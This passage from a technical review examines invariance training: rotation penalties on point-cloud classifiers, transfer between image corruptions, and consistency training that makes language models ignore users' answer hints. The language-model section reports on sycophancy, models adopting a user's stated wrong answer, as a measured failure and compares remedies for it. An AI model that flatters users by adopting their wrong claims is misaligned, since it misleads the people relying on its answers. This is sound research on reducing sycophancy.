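In the first run, nine architectures gained from the penalty and RISurConv lost 13.9 points. Excluding RISurConv, the averages are 90.4% for the baseline, 91.6% with augmentation and 92.0% with the penalty.

Most of the individual gains are too small to trust. Resampling the test shapes gives 95% intervals of about ±2 points, and the intervals with and without the penalty are separate for only three networks: PointNet, RIConv++ and RISurConv. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, especially when both networks classify the same shapes. The intervals also do not account for variation between training runs. PointNet's gain of 3.6 points disappeared over three runs, in which it scored 92.8% without the penalty and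 92.6% with it. The gain came from an unusually weak baseline in the first run.

About half of RIConv++'s gain remained, but that 1.8 points is not much larger than the spread between its baseline runs. RISurConv did badly in all three runs, so its loss is the only change in clean accuracy that clearly exceeds the noise. The other nine networks gained 0.6 points on average over the three runs.

This comparison doesn't measure the full effect of rotation training on clean accuracy. Every network, including the baselines, trained on shapes turned by up to about 80 degrees around one axis and 30 or 40 around the others, so the comparison leaves out any clean accuracy lost to those rotations.

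### Where the gains on corrupted shapes came from

On ModelNet40-C, average accuracy was 72.1% for the baseline, 72.1% with augmentation and 74.0% with the penalty. RISurConv again distorts the averages. Without it, they are 72.4%, 74.2% and 75.4%, so augmentation also raised average accuracy for the other architectures.

Five networks gained more from the penalty than the choice of test shapes could explain: PointNet (10.3 points), RIConv (7.5), PointMLP (6.2), RIConv++ (4.8) and PointNet++ (4.5). All of these except RIConv also gained clearly in each of the three training runs. DGCNN lost 1.8 points and VN-DGCNN lost 4.0. Averaged over the three runs, they lost 1.0 and 3.0 points, and DGCNN's loss was within the variation between runs.

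The gains came mostly from two of the 15 corruptions. "Lidar" imitates a laser scan from one side, and "occlusion" hides whatever a viewer on one side couldn't see. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the ten networks:

| Corruption | Baseline accuracy | Change with augmentation | Change with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | 36.4% | +17.0 | +13.4 |
| Occlusion | 43.4% | +12.3 | +10.5 |
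| Stray background points | 29.9% | −1.9 | −1.4 |
| Impulse noise | 69.6% | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Extra points near the surface | 75.3% | −2.2 | +2.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 88.3% | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Missing clusters of points | 88.1% | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Rotation | 82.0% | −5.4 | −1.3 |
| Shear | 79.4% | −5.6 | −1.1 |

Lidar and occlusion account for about 85% of the penalty's total gain. Augmentation improved accuracy on both even more, so the altered views are enough to produce these gains. But augmentation also lowered accuracy by between five and six points on rotation, shear and three kinds of bending, which cancelled its gains in the overall average. The penalty lowered accuracy on those five corruptions by at most 1.3 points. Even these losses may be mostly due to RISurConv, because a 14-point loss in one network lowers the average of ten by 1.4 points.

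The penalty raised DGCNN's accuracy on the targeted corruptions, by 6.4 points on lidar and 11.6 on occlusion. The network's overall accuracy still fell because small losses on the bending corruptions outweighed those gains.

Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a corruption improves only if the corruption resembles a training view and the baseline leaves enough *headroom* (room for improvement). Accuracy improved little on missing clusters, which resemble the hidden-point views but which the baseline already handles well. It also improved little on stray background points, which leave plenty of headroom but resemble no training view. The rule fits most of the table, although only background points really test what happens when there is headroom but no matching view. Accuracy on impulse noise, which moves a few points a long way, rose 5.8 points even though they class it as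 unlike the training views and without headroom.

The rotation row provides little evidence about large rotations, because the benchmark's rotations of up to 15 degrees lie well inside the range that every baseline had trained on. Sun and colleagues also report that the gains on lidar and occlusion hold steady across severities, but they could not define severities for these two corruptions and used five viewing angles instead, so the result shows only that the gains are similar across those angles.

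The close match between training and test data also affects how much the two large gains mean. Sun and colleagues allow training on similar corruptions if researchers disclose it, but *Benchmarking and Analyzing Point Cloud Classification under Corruptions* (2022), which introduced the separate ModelNet-C benchmark, forbids it. The hidden-point views would probably not be allowed as training data under that rule.

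### Why RISurConv collapsed

For the first ten epochs with the penalty, RISurConv's validation accuracy stayed near chance, between 10% and 19%, while the penalty fell almost to zero. As described earlier, a network can lower an invariance penalty by giving every input nearly the same embedding.

Chowdhury and colleagues stabilized RISurConv's training by raising λ gradually from 0 to 0.5 over the first ten epochs. With this warmup, its clean accuracy rose from 74.3% to 90.4%, slightly above its baseline, and its corrupted accuracy rose from 62.4% to 76.2%. These figures come from an earlier set of single runs on eight architectures. The warmup improved the corruption scores of five and worsened those of three, so it helps with unstable training but is not a general improvement.

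The penalty can't be the only cause, since RISurConv also fell to 73.2% clean accuracy in the augmentation control. It seems to have trouble learning from strongly altered shapes at the start of training, and the comparison's short schedule of 80 epochs may have made this worse. Zhang, Yang and Xiang trained RISurConv for 450 epochs and warn that it may need longer training than other networks. They report 95.6% to 96.0% accuracy on the full ModelNet40, while the comparison used far fewer shapes.

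Too large a penalty weight can cause a similar failure in other networks. Chowdhury and colleagues varied λ for three architectures and measured clean accuracy on 300 shapes:

| λ | PointNet++ | PointNet | RIConv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83.7% | 92.3% | 87.0% |
| 0.25 | 85.0% | 93.7% | 89.0% |
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 1 | 78.7% | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 47.3% | 90.0% | 89.3% |

At λ = 2, PointNet++'s embeddings became very stable, with noise drift falling to 0.009, but the model lost nearly half its accuracy. PointNet and RIConv trained normally at the same λ, so whether a given value is safe depends on the architecture.

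Each table entry comes from a single run, and with 300 shapes the sampling error alone is nearly two percentage points. The first PointNet++ run at λ = 0.5 ended at 68.0%, and the table shows a second run with a new seed. The run at λ = 2 was not repeated, so some of its drop in accuracy could also be due to bad luck in training. There was also no run at λ = 0, which would have shown how much the smallest penalties reduced accuracy.

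### Wider rotation augmentation

The penalty's rotated views covered every orientation, but they improved the standard networks' accuracy on large turns only a little. DGCNN's accuracy on shapes turned by 120 degrees rose from 65.3% to 69.7%. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore kept the penalty and widened the ordinary augmentation to cover full turns around all three axes. They tested the five standard networks every 10 degrees around four kinds of axis, for a total of 144 combinations of angle and axis type.

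Accuracy became nearly the same at every angle, but at a lower level. DGCNN's clean accuracy fell from 95.0% to 84.7%, and its accuracy under noise fell from 87.3% to 72.0%. Another DGCNN with the penalty and the narrower range scored 93.7% and 81.3% on the same tests, so the typical loss may be closer to nine points on each.

RIConv++'s accuracy stayed between 90.7% and 94.7% throughout. On average, PointMLP was 3.7 percentage points below it, DGCNN 7.6, PointTransformer 8.0, PointNet 9.1 and PointNet++ 10.4. PointNet++ was already 10.3 points behind on upright shapes, so its deficit is a general loss of accuracy rather than a failure at particular angles. The gap was the same at angles skipped in training.

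Most of DGCNN's drop in accuracy must come from the network or its training, rather than from losing the cue of ModelNet40's recognisable standard poses. RIConv++ cannot use the pose of the whole object, yet with the penalty it averaged 93.4% on clean shapes, within a point of DGCNN's 94.1%. A rotation-invariant classifier can therefore reach that accuracy on these classes.

Guo, Amayri and colleagues argue in *Enhancing Rotation-Invariant 3D Learning with Global Pose Awareness and Attention Mechanisms* that hand-designed invariant features discard global pose information, which makes similar structures in different positions hard to tell apart. The same result shows that any such confusion lowered RIConv++'s accuracy very little on these ten classes.

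An earlier version of the rotation test was misleading because it used only 30 test shapes. The gap between PointNet++ and RIConv++ seemed to begin at particular angles, anywhere from 10 to 110 degrees depending on the axis, but these thresholds disappeared when the test used 300 shapes.

### Ten classes and 450 training shapes

The ModelNet40 networks learned only ten of the 40 classes, from 450 shapes, including those used for validation, while the full training set has 9,843. The ten classes also exclude objects such as bottles and vases, which look the same when turned about their vertical axis. The main comparison used three training runs per network, but the augmentation control, the λ sweep and the wider rotations used only one each, so differences of a point or two in those experiments mean little.

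Chowdhury and colleagues checked whether the results depended on the choice of classes by training two of the architectures on ten other classes, which proved harder, again with a single run each. The penalty raised RIConv++'s accuracy from 81.9% to 84.3% on clean shapes and from 70.0% to 75.1% on corrupted ones. It raised PointNet++'s accuracy on corrupted shapes from 58.8% to 61.1%, but lowered its clean accuracy from 71.7% to 67.2%. The penalty had not reduced PointNet++'s clean accuracy on the original classes, so that result may not carry over to harder ones.

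## How far do the gains carry to shifts that were not trained for?

Training against one nuisance usually helps with similar nuisances, but it may not help with others and may even reduce accuracy on them. This is because a network can learn a strategy that works only for the transformations used in training. For example, salt-and-pepper noise turns scattered pixels pure black or white. A network could learn to discount such pixels, but that would not help against uniform noise, which changes every pixel by a random amount.

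Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained ResNet-50 networks on photographs in 16 everyday categories, using one kind of distortion per network. Each network beat human observers by a wide margin on its own distortion. On other distortions, the training helped slightly in a few cases and hurt in several. Networks trained on salt-and-pepper noise were close to chance (6%) on uniform noise, as were networks trained on uniform noise and tested on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to people.

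Training on more distortions did not make networks robust to an untrained one. Two further networks trained on eight distortions did well on all of them, but scored only 11 to 14% on the one type of noise left out. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%. The uniform-noise test was especially hard because its images were also grey and low in contrast.

### Measuring similarity

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how similar augmentations are to test corruptions. Write g(x) for the last hidden features of an ordinary network. They describe a transformation t by the average change it makes to these features:

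v(t) = average over images x of [g(t(x)) − g(x)]

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

MSD = min over sampled augmentations a of ‖v(a) − v̄‖

where v̄ is the average of v over random draws of the corruption. They use the closest sample because a few similar training images can be enough. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise (a kind of salt-and-pepper noise) and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mixture was almost zero.

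They then trained a network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 possible subsets of nine basic operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between MSD and error was above 0.6, where 1 means the two orderings match perfectly. Brightness was one of the exceptions. Some similarities are easy to overlook. For instance, blending shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur. Removing the exact test corruptions from the training set, as AugMix does, can therefore leave very similar transformations in it.

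To see how much this matters, Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that an ordinary ResNet-50 made about as many errors as on ImageNet-C:

| Training method | Error, ImageNet-C | Error, new corruptions | Improvement, ImageNet-C | Improvement, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
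| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 52.4% | 55.8% | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 | 5.3 |

On ten new corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its improvement, while training on patches of noise kept only an eighth. Much of what remained came from two of the corruptions. Without those two, the error was 57.4% for ordinary training, 57.2% for noise patches and 54.3% for AugMix. The new corruptions are not simply harder, since five networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent rise in error on them. But the losses would probably be smaller on a random selection of new corruptions, because these were chosen to be unlike ImageNet-C.

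Mintun and colleagues recommend keeping a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. The four validation corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich supply are too similar to the other 15 for this purpose.

### The frequency account

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) offers an explanation for some of these patterns. Any picture is a sum of waves, in which low frequencies make up the broad areas of light and dark and high frequencies make up the fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly, so the noise obscures fine detail first. A network trained on noisy pictures learns to rely less on fine detail. This should also improve its accuracy under blur, which removes fine detail, but reduce its accuracy under fog and reduced contrast,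 which mainly affect the low frequencies.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet. In the "filter" column, the network trained without added noise, but a filter removed the fine detail from every picture:

| Test pictures | Ordinary | Noise training | Filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 74.5% | 78.3% |
| Glass blur | 56.8% | 80.5% | 87.7% | 76.2% |
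| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 89.3% | 88.4% |
| Defocus blur | 84.6% | 83.7% | 90.6% | 92.3% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 81.9% | 94.6% |
| Reduced contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 69.2% | 95.3% |

The filter alone raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, which is good evidence for the account. On ImageNet, the opposite filter, which removes the lowest frequencies, raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. Noise training lowered accuracy on fog to 47.4%, raised it on Gaussian noise to 69.6%, and lowered clean accuracy from 76.2% to 74.3%.

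The benefit for blur is less reliable. On CIFAR-10, noise training slightly lowered accuracy on defocus blur and cost 3.6 points on motion blur.

Average accuracy can hide such losses. Noise training raised average accuracy over the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 82.9%, but the mean corruption error, measured here relative to the ordinary network, fell only from 100 to 98. The error on fog nearly tripled, and that increase counts heavily because the error on each corruption is divided by the ordinary network's error, which was low on fog.

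Frequency does not fully explain which gains carry over. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average energy as fog at each frequency, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because photographs carry so much of their information there. Another possible reason is that fog has a structure that random noise lacks, even when their energies match.

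Broader training avoided most of these conflicts. AutoAugment, without its brightness and contrast operations, improved accuracy on clean pictures and on 14 of the 15 corruptions. Yin and colleagues also trained networks on all but one of the available corruptions. When impulse noise was left out, accuracy on it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for the ordinary network. This seems to contradict what Geirhos and colleagues found, perhaps because the training set still contained two other kinds of noise at the same severity, and because the pictures in the earlier study were probably much harder to recognise.

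Newer networks can show the same narrow transfer. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained vision transformer on 10,000 blurred or noisy photographs. The strongest blur training raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%. Blur training barely affected accuracy on noisy photographs, noise training barely affected accuracy on blurred ones, and neither changed clean accuracy much. The frequency account would predict that noise training helps somewhat on blurred photographs. That benefit may not have appeared because brief fine-tuning may change a network's reliance on fine detail less than training from scratch does. With only 1,000 test photographs, a change of a point or two could also have gone unnoticed.

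### Natural shifts

Evidence on natural shifts is less consistent. Mintun and colleagues note that two studies from 2020 disagreed about whether gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. They suggest that gains carry over when the real and synthetic corruptions are similar, and that the two studies' datasets may have differed in this respect. They did not test this on real photographs.

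Natural shifts also tend to change several things at once, as remounting the motion sensors apparently did in the 2026 *GINIO* experiment. Invariance to one of those changes may then prevent only part of the drop in performance.

### Rotations and small pixel changes

Robustness to rotation can conflict with robustness to worst-case pixel changes. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020), in *Can we have it all?*, found that training on wider rotations made networks more stable under rotation but less stable under pixel changes. This also happened in rotation-equivariant networks. Training on larger pixel changes had the opposite effect. They then tried to combine the two in a VGG network on CIFAR-10:

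| Training | Clean | Random rotation | Worst-case pixel changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes only | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Rotations, then pixel changes | 81.0% | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| Pixel changes, then rotations | 85.5% | 84.0% | 0.0% |
| Both together | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Both together, gradually harder | 65.0% | 61.4% | 36.0% |

Training on one nuisance and then the other left the network robust only to the second. Training on both together gave some robustness to each but greatly reduced clean accuracy. Making the rotations and pixel changes gradually harder recovered about ten points of the lost accuracy.

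Kamath and colleagues also prove a trade-off in a simple model. Each input has one feature that matches the label with probability p and is unaffected by rotation. It also has d weak features that together reveal the label but change places when the input rotates. If a classifier is right with probability at least 1 − η under every pixel change of up to 4/√d, then

accuracy under random rotation ≤ 1 − (m/d)(1 − ηp/(1 − p))

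where m/d is the smallest rotation as a fraction of a full turn. They point out that for half-turns this bound approaches 50%, no better than guessing, as p approaches ½ and η approaches 0.

However, those two limits are incompatible. An attacker who knows the label can make the weak features look exactly like those of the other class, so η cannot be less than 1 − p. The bound is then at least 1 − (m/d)(1 − p), which is never below p, the best possible accuracy under attack. With p = 0.9, the bound for half-turns is at least 95%. The theorem is therefore compatible with a mild conflict, and the evidence for a severe one comes from the experiments.

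### Ignoring changes that alter the label

Networks can also ignore changes they should notice. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, demonstrated this with an invertible network, which keeps every detail of a picture in its final features and can be run backwards. The network uses only 1,000 of these features to classify ImageNet photographs. They combined those 1,000 from one photograph with the remaining features from another and ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but got exactly the same class probabilities as the first. The network's error rate on ordinary photographs was 29.5%, similar to the 28.7% of a standard VGG19. They also searched for similar failures in a ResNet-152 and found them.

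Jacobsen and colleagues blame the usual classification loss, which does little to make a network learn further evidence once it can predict the label. To test this, they added a single pixel to each MNIST digit, whose position revealed the class. A ResNet made no errors with the pixel but misclassified 73.8% of digits without it, because it had learned to ignore the digit's shape. For an invertible network, adding a loss that discourages it from leaving class information in its unused features cut the error without the pixel from 57.1% to 34.7%.

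Training for robustness can make networks more likely to miss changes that alter the correct label. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) reported this effect in networks trained against small pixel changes, compared with ordinary networks. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) measured it on MNIST. They changed digits, within the limits used in robustness research, until people read them as a different digit, and asked 40 people to label the results.

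A mathematical proof guarantees that one network classifies at least 87% of the test set correctly even when each pixel changes by up to 0.4, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. On 100 digits that a program had altered within this limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with human labels only 63% of the time. On 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that no change of this size alters the correct label.

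Clean accuracy does not reveal this failure. An undefended network and five robust ones all scored 99% on ordinary MNIST digits. On digits whose pixels were changed by up to 0.4 and which people then read as a different digit, the undefended network matched the human label 51% of the time and the robust ones between 8% and 27%. MNIST digits are centred and cleanly drawn, so the test set contains few images that would expose the problem.

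Training against smaller pixel changes reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 did worse than undefended ones on the altered digits. Adding small rotations and shifts to the robust training made the networks agree with people more often, but those trained against large pixel changes still did worse than the undefended network.

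### Does learned invariance survive on new data?

A network may learn to ignore rotation on its training images and still respond to it on others. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, tested this with small fully connected networks trained on MNIST digits in all four quarter-turn orientations. They left out the 9s to avoid confusion with the 6s. One network had built-in invariance, one used only augmentation, and one added a penalty on differences between the logits:

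| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference between orientations |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 |
| Augmentation + penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 |

As the digits were blended step by step with pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, the augmented network's predictions quickly became less invariant, while those of the other two networks stayed nearly invariant. The augmented network seems to have learned separate features for each orientation, which may not give the same result on unfamiliar pictures.

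The penalty reduced accuracy by about six points, possibly because it made the network less sensitive to every change in the input. Moskalev and colleagues measured such a drop in sensitivity, but for linear networks they proved only that minimising the penalty cannot raise the maximum sensitivity. They also chose a penalty weight large enough to make the network rely on nearly the same parts of the picture in every orientation. A smaller weight would probably have reduced accuracy less.

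Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. They pasted objects onto landscape photographs and trained ResNet-18 networks to ignore one of 18 transformations each, such as rotation, blur or a change of hue. Their *sensitivity* score is the distance between the features of two versions of an input, divided by the average distance between two random inputs, so 0 means perfect invariance:

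| Test pictures | Trained on this transformation | Trained on another | Trained on none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training objects | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| New objects | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Random patterns | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.45 |

Invariance carried over almost completely to new objects. On CIFAR-10, the trained networks were still less sensitive than the untrained ones, but their advantage shrank from 0.25 to 0.07. Learning to ignore one transformation gave almost no invariance to the others, which matches the narrow transfer between corruptions.

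The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Moskalev and colleagues asked whether a network stays as invariant as it was on its training data, while Speicher and colleagues asked whether it stays more invariant than a network without that training. On CIFAR-10, the trained network became less invariant, with sensitivity rising from 0.14 to 0.37, but it was still more invariant than the network without that training, whose sensitivity was 0.44. Differences in design could also affect the results. Moskalev and colleagues used a fully connected network and measured changes in its predictions, while Speicher and colleagues used a convolutional network and measured relative distances between its features.

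Speicher and colleagues also tested how much the choice of invariances matters when a network's features are reused for a new task. Features invariant to more transformations than the new task required did just as well, while missing invariances quickly lowered accuracy. But extra invariance did harm when it removed information the new task needed. In one experiment, the researchers pasted small objects at random onto CIFAR-10 pictures and trained a network to classify the pictures and ignore the objects. With a new final layer, this network identified the pasted object only 15% of the time, compared with 56% for a network trained on the plain pictures.

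## Does the same trade-off appear in language models?

The same trade-off partly appears in language models. Training a language model to ignore a user's guess usually changes its accuracy on ordinary questions by only a few points, but it also makes the model ignore guesses that are right. The largest losses on ordinary tests came from training on a weaker model's answers and from the way the model was fine-tuned.

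### Nuisances in text

For a model that answers multiple-choice questions, the usual nuisances are a reworded question, a different prompt format (such as "A." instead of "(A)"), reordered answer options, and an irrelevant cue, such as "I think the answer is B". *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording questions left average accuracy fairly stable but changed many individual answers.

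Changes to a text are harder to verify as harmless than small rotations of an image. A rotation's size is a single number, and if chairs are still recognisable at 10 degrees, they are at 5. Wording has no such measure, because adding "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that researchers usually build paraphrases with preset strategies or similarity filters, and a filter might well accept a sentence changed only by adding "not". For *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write ten versions of each question, then checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same.

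Reordering the options is safe as long as no option refers to another, as "both A and C" does. A user's guess is less clear-cut because, like the nuisance cue in the two-cue example, it may be evidence about the correct answer even though it doesn't change that answer.

### Training on the clean-prompt answer

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to adopt the user's stated view. To reduce it, Chua and colleagues first collect the model's answer y to a clean prompt x. They then add a hint to the prompt, which gives x′, and fine-tune the model to give the same answer by minimising

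−log p(y | x′)

This method needs no correct labels. Unlike the general invariance penalty, it doesn't reward a model for giving the same answer to every question, because the targets are the original model's answers, which differ between questions.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compare this output method with one that acts on the activations, the features inside the network. If h₀ gives the original model's activations and h those of the model in training, the loss is the average of

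‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens (words or parts of words) that the two prompts share at the end.

### Accuracy on ordinary questions

Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 10,000 question prompts, each with a hint naming a randomly chosen option, and 10,000 general instructions. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when a hint pointed to it. Training cut this figure from 23 percentage points to 3. A control model, trained on its own answers to prompts without hints, scored 16. For eight cues not in the training data, the average fell from 43 to 27, compared with 38 for the control.

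Accuracy on ordinary questions was 62.9% before training, 61.5% after it and 61.1% for the control. The margins of error are more than two points, so the drop may be due to chance. If it is real, the control's similar drop suggests that it came from fine-tuning on the model's own answers and not from learning to ignore hints.

The training did not help with every nuisance. Swapping the order of two options changed the model's choice in 49% of cases, compared with 51% before training, and its answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. Transfer between image corruptions is similarly narrow.

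Irpan and colleagues trained five newer models with hints that always named a wrong option. They tested them on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions, with and without such hints:

| Model | Avoids the hinted wrong answer: before → output / activation training | Ordinary MMLU accuracy: before → output / activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% → 61.7% / 64.0% | 61.0% → 61.6% / 58.6% |
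| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% → 80.0% / 82.4% | 76.9% → 78.7% / 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% → 74.0% / 73.3% | 65.9% → 66.0% / 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% → 79.5% / 80.1% | 81.4% → 82.3% / 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% → 89.2% / 86.7% | 90.3% → 89.1% / 87.8% |

Output training did not harm the Gemma models' MMLU accuracy, but it lowered Gemini's by 1.2 points. The 95% intervals before and after barely overlap, so Gemini's loss is probably real, although Irpan and colleagues write that output training did not harm MMLU accuracy. Activation training lowered Gemini's accuracy by 2.5 points and made it only slightly better at resisting hints. Gemini already avoided 86% of the wrong answers, so it had the least room to improve, and it also had the most accuracy to lose.

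### Correct hints lose their influence too

An ordinary benchmark contains no hints, so it can't show whether the model has stopped using good ones. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested this directly in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,213 questions with four methods: the output and activation methods, a method that matches attention patterns, and rate matching. Rate matching, from *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), rewards a model for choosing the hinted option about as often with the hint as without it.

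Before training, wrong hints overturned 49% of Gemma's correct answers and 56% of Llama's. After training, they overturned 9 to 26% for Gemma and 4 to 35% for Llama, depending on the method. Accuracy without hints changed by at most five points in either direction, though this is based on only 216 questions. But correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, and with the hint placed before the options, the difference between the drop for correct hints and the drop for wrong hints ranged from −2 to +7 points.

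Whether this matters depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model answers a share k of questions correctly without help, a share r of hints are right, and the model follows a share φ of hints, whether they are right or wrong. If the hints are no better or worse on the questions the model knows,

accuracy with hints = k + φ(r − k)

For k = 0.6 and φ = 0.5, accuracy is 70% if 80% of the hints are right and 40% if only 20% are. A model that learned to ignore hints would score 60% in both cases, which is 10 points lower in the first and 20 points higher in the second. Following hints indiscriminately therefore improves accuracy only if users are right more often than the model is. In the training data that Gupta and colleagues used, only 20% of the hints were right, so ignoring them was the better policy there.

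GPT-3.5 showed a similar loss on tasks that require a model to follow the user's text even when it looks wrong, such as copying a passage without correcting its mistakes. Accuracy on these tasks fell from 52.4% to 49.5% in Chua and colleagues' control model and to 45.0% with hint training, so more than half of the 7.4-point drop came from the hints.

Current models show the same link without any retraining. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared frontier and open-weight models, with and without simple remedies such as a system prompt that warns against sycophancy. Models that adopted fewer of a user's wrong claims also made less use of helpful new information, with a correlation of 0.90 among the open-weight models. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* that the two behaviours rely on overlapping parts of the network,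 which may be why remedies for sycophancy often make models worse at using helpful information.

Training a model to ignore hints need not lower its accuracy when the hints carry no information. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, with hints that were right exactly half the time. Their test questions had two options, so such hints were no better than guessing at random. Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77.0% to 84.4% without hints, from 70.1% to 83.3% with wrong hints and from 83.8% to 91.9% with right ones.

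Training with correct labels, which consistency training doesn't use, may explain part of the gain without hints. The 77.0% baseline is also suspiciously low, since the smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 84.3% before training and gained only 0.8 points. However, when every training hint was wrong, Qwen3-4B learned to answer against hints, and the share of its answers that stayed the same after a correct hint fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

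### Building in invariance to option order

*Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) changed the architecture so that the order of the options cannot affect the answer. A language model normally numbers its tokens from first to last, and each token can use information only from earlier ones. Set-LLM gives every option the same starting number, which would be 6 if the question's tokens are numbered 0 to 5.

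Set-LLM also stops the tokens of one option from using those of another. Otherwise the model could not distinguish the pair "Paris is great" and "London is awful" from the pair "Paris is awful" and "London is great", because both pairs have the same words at the same positions. With both changes, reordering the options only reorders the features, so the output stays the same.

A pretrained model needs further training to work with these changes. Egressy and Stühmer therefore gave the ordinary and modified versions the same extra instruction data and fine-tuned each version on each benchmark. The results for Gemma 2B were:

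| Benchmark | Ordinary, random order | Ordinary, worst order | Set-LLM, any order |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 84.0% | 77.3% | 85.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.3% | 26.9% | 65.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.9% | 68.5% | 80.2% |
| SIQA | 74.3% | 64.0% | 76.2% |

Across five models and four benchmarks, Set-LLM beat the ordinary model's random-order accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. One exception was Gemma 7B on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy fell from 85.5% to 84.9%. Without the extra instruction data, Gemma 2B gained only 0.2 to 2.6 points.

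Yang and colleagues' theorem would predict this. When the options are in random order, their order is unrelated to which one is correct, so a model loses no useful information by ignoring it.

### Penalising disagreement between paraphrases

A paraphrase penalty can fail in the same way as a penalty on images. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that a model trained only to agree with itself across paraphrases answered "Yes" to every question, whatever the scan showed, and its accuracy fell to chance. The remedy was to add a loss on the correct answer to the symmetric KL penalty:

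consistency loss + λ · classification loss

Here λ weights the classification loss, the reverse of the usual convention.

*Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains on both the original and the altered wording and penalizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two outputs. This method recovered much of the performance that models lose on altered prompts. *RoParQ* (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on paraphrased questions without such a penalty and raised the model's consistency score from 2.186 to 2.629. That score depends on how much accuracy varies between wordings, so it can rise even if accuracy falls. The effect of paraphrase training on accuracy on the original wording is therefore much less certain than the effect of training against hints.

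### Separating the causes of a loss

Training on poor target answers can reduce accuracy more than losing the information in a hint. Irpan and colleagues also trained their models on old answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo. Gemini's MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4% after this training, but only to 89.1% when it trained on its own answers. The prompts had the same kind of hints in both cases, so lost information can't explain the difference. Gemma 2 27B, however, scored 77.3% after training on the old answers, slightly above its original 76.9%.

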